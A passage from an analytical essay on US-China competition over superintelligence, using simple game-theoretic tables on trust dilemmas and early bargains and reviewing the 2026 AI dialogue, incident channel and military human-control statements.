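| It holds back and the rival races | 1 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a government does better by racing whatever its rival does. In a trust dilemma, it would rather hold back if it were sure its rival would too. With these scores, holding back is worthwhile if the rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If holding back alone meant losing the country's independence, and so scored −7 instead of 1, the government would have to be 90 per cent sure. Katzke and Futerman therefore put their hopes in verification.

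Their argument depends on governments preferring mutual restraint to winning. That is plausible for a government that fears losing control of the technology, but at a summit in November President Trump called superintelligence "almost completely good", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The danger to democracy may also matter less to the decision-makers than to the public, since the decision-makers would hold the new power. It would matter even less to a government that isn't democratic.

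Compliance might be harder to verify than Katzke and Futerman expect. They write that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, conditions under which verification has worked before. But Anthropic expects ordinary frontier models to help build their own successors, so the project to watch might be a company's main commercial product. Civilian and military work also look alike in biology. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme.

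Some heads of AI companies have also argued for slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI, and OpenAI's, Sam Altman, has said that slowing internal development hurt his company competitively. Senior Chinese experts rejected the idea at a forum in Hong Kong, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee, said that "development is paramount". Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. A Chinese reader of Anthropic's paper from May might well suspect that the company wanted China to slow down more than the United States.

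### Why uncertain rivals might agree

In an early bargain, the sides would agree on what the winner could and couldn't do without knowing who would win. Each side would have a reason to protect the loser, because it might lose. In the same way, a person cutting a cake has a reason to cut it evenly if someone else chooses the first piece.

The effect is strongest when losing everything would hurt more than winning everything would please. Suppose the leader in AI would take 0.95 of what two countries are competing for and leave the other 0.05, while an early bargain would limit the leader to 0.65 and leave the other 0.35. Suppose also that each government values a share at its square root, so the first tenth matters much more than the last. The table compares bargaining early with not bargaining, for a government with different chances of ending up ahead.

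| Chance of ending up ahead | Average value without a bargain | Average value with a bargain |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 50 per cent | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 70 per cent | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 90 per cent | 0.90 | 0.78 |

At even odds, both governments prefer the bargain. Once one of them thinks it has more than about a 69 per cent chance of winning, it would rather refuse and try to win. These terms are therefore available only while the outcome is in doubt, which is the main reason to hurry. Both sides must also believe the outcome is in doubt. If each government put its own chance at 70 per cent, both would refuse, although they couldn't both be right. American leaders who already consider their country the world leader in superintelligence may think the time for equal terms has passed.

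The Outer Space Treaty is a partial precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and dozens of other countries signed it in 1967, two years before the first Moon landing. It forbids any country to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies as its territory. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first human into orbit, but the United States was catching up, and neither could be sure of reaching the Moon first. The treaty is still in force and no country has claimed the Moon, though so far no country could have made much use of it.

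### Why the winner might discard the bargain

Uncertainty helps governments reach an agreement but doesn't help enforce it afterwards. In the example, the winner would value keeping the bargain at about 0.81 and breaking it at about 0.97. Its reasons for signing would be gone, because it would know that it hadn't lost. Similarly, a country that can get to resources in space has a motive to read the Outer Space Treaty in its own favour. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets American companies own what they mine in space. The American government says this is consistent with the treaty, because owning minerals isn't the same as claiming territory, but some other governments dispute that.

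A promise that might be broken can still have value. If each side thought the winner would keep its word half the time, the bargain at even odds would be worth about 0.65, compared with 0.60 without one. A bargain the winner was certain to break would leave both sides no worse off, as long as nobody had given anything up for it. But an agreement to slow down or open data centres requires concessions in advance, and an honest government could fall behind a dishonest one by complying.

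Governments that wanted an early bargain to last would therefore have to agree at the same time on how to enforce it. Shared control of chips, or assets held by a third country, would be much easier to arrange while governments are roughly equal and unsure who will lead than after one has pulled ahead. A leader with a large enough advantage could still escape either arrangement.

### What the United States and China have agreed

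The American and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, mostly about accidents. On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries set up a system to warn each other of AI incidents, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Controls on chip exports were not up for negotiation. Four days later China's commerce ministry said that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

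Chinese President Xi Jinping finished a state visit to Washington on 25 September. The two governments then announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel in almost the same words, but used different names for the technology. The table's September quotations are from ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), and its November quotations are from Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

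| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
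| Military AI, after the November meeting | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | "ensure that AI remains under human control" |

Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the governments agreed to discuss systems far more capable than people. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and kept using its own. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that the ministry's spokesman also called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation".

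When Bessent described the purpose of the dialogue on 10 November, he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping people in command of them, and he wanted to prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences. A week later the public statements still didn't cover who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

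Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions by itself. The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting mentions human control but no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in November 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

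It is doubtful whether the promised November exchange took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. But in early December, Free Press Journal, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. It added that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.

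The published terms commit the governments to little beyond talking and setting up the channel. They don't limit the training of any model, provide for inspections or restrict American export controls, which Washington has since extended to chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent has said that American companies must keep their technological advantage. The United States is therefore trying to preserve its lead while it talks, much as Anthropic recommends. The published terms also don't cover what a country that got far ahead would owe the others.

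Modest talks can still lead to larger agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, promised in 1971 to tell each other at once about certain nuclear accidents, and agreed their first limits on strategic weapons in 1972. By then each could survive an attack and retaliate, so the limits rested on an existing balance. For the Chinese and American incident channel, Gong Ke suggests starting with a common definition of an AI accident and a list of incidents that each side must report. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

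The AI talks grew out of the trade consultations, so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them. In September the two governments extended their trade truce by two months beyond 10 November, to about 10 January 2027.
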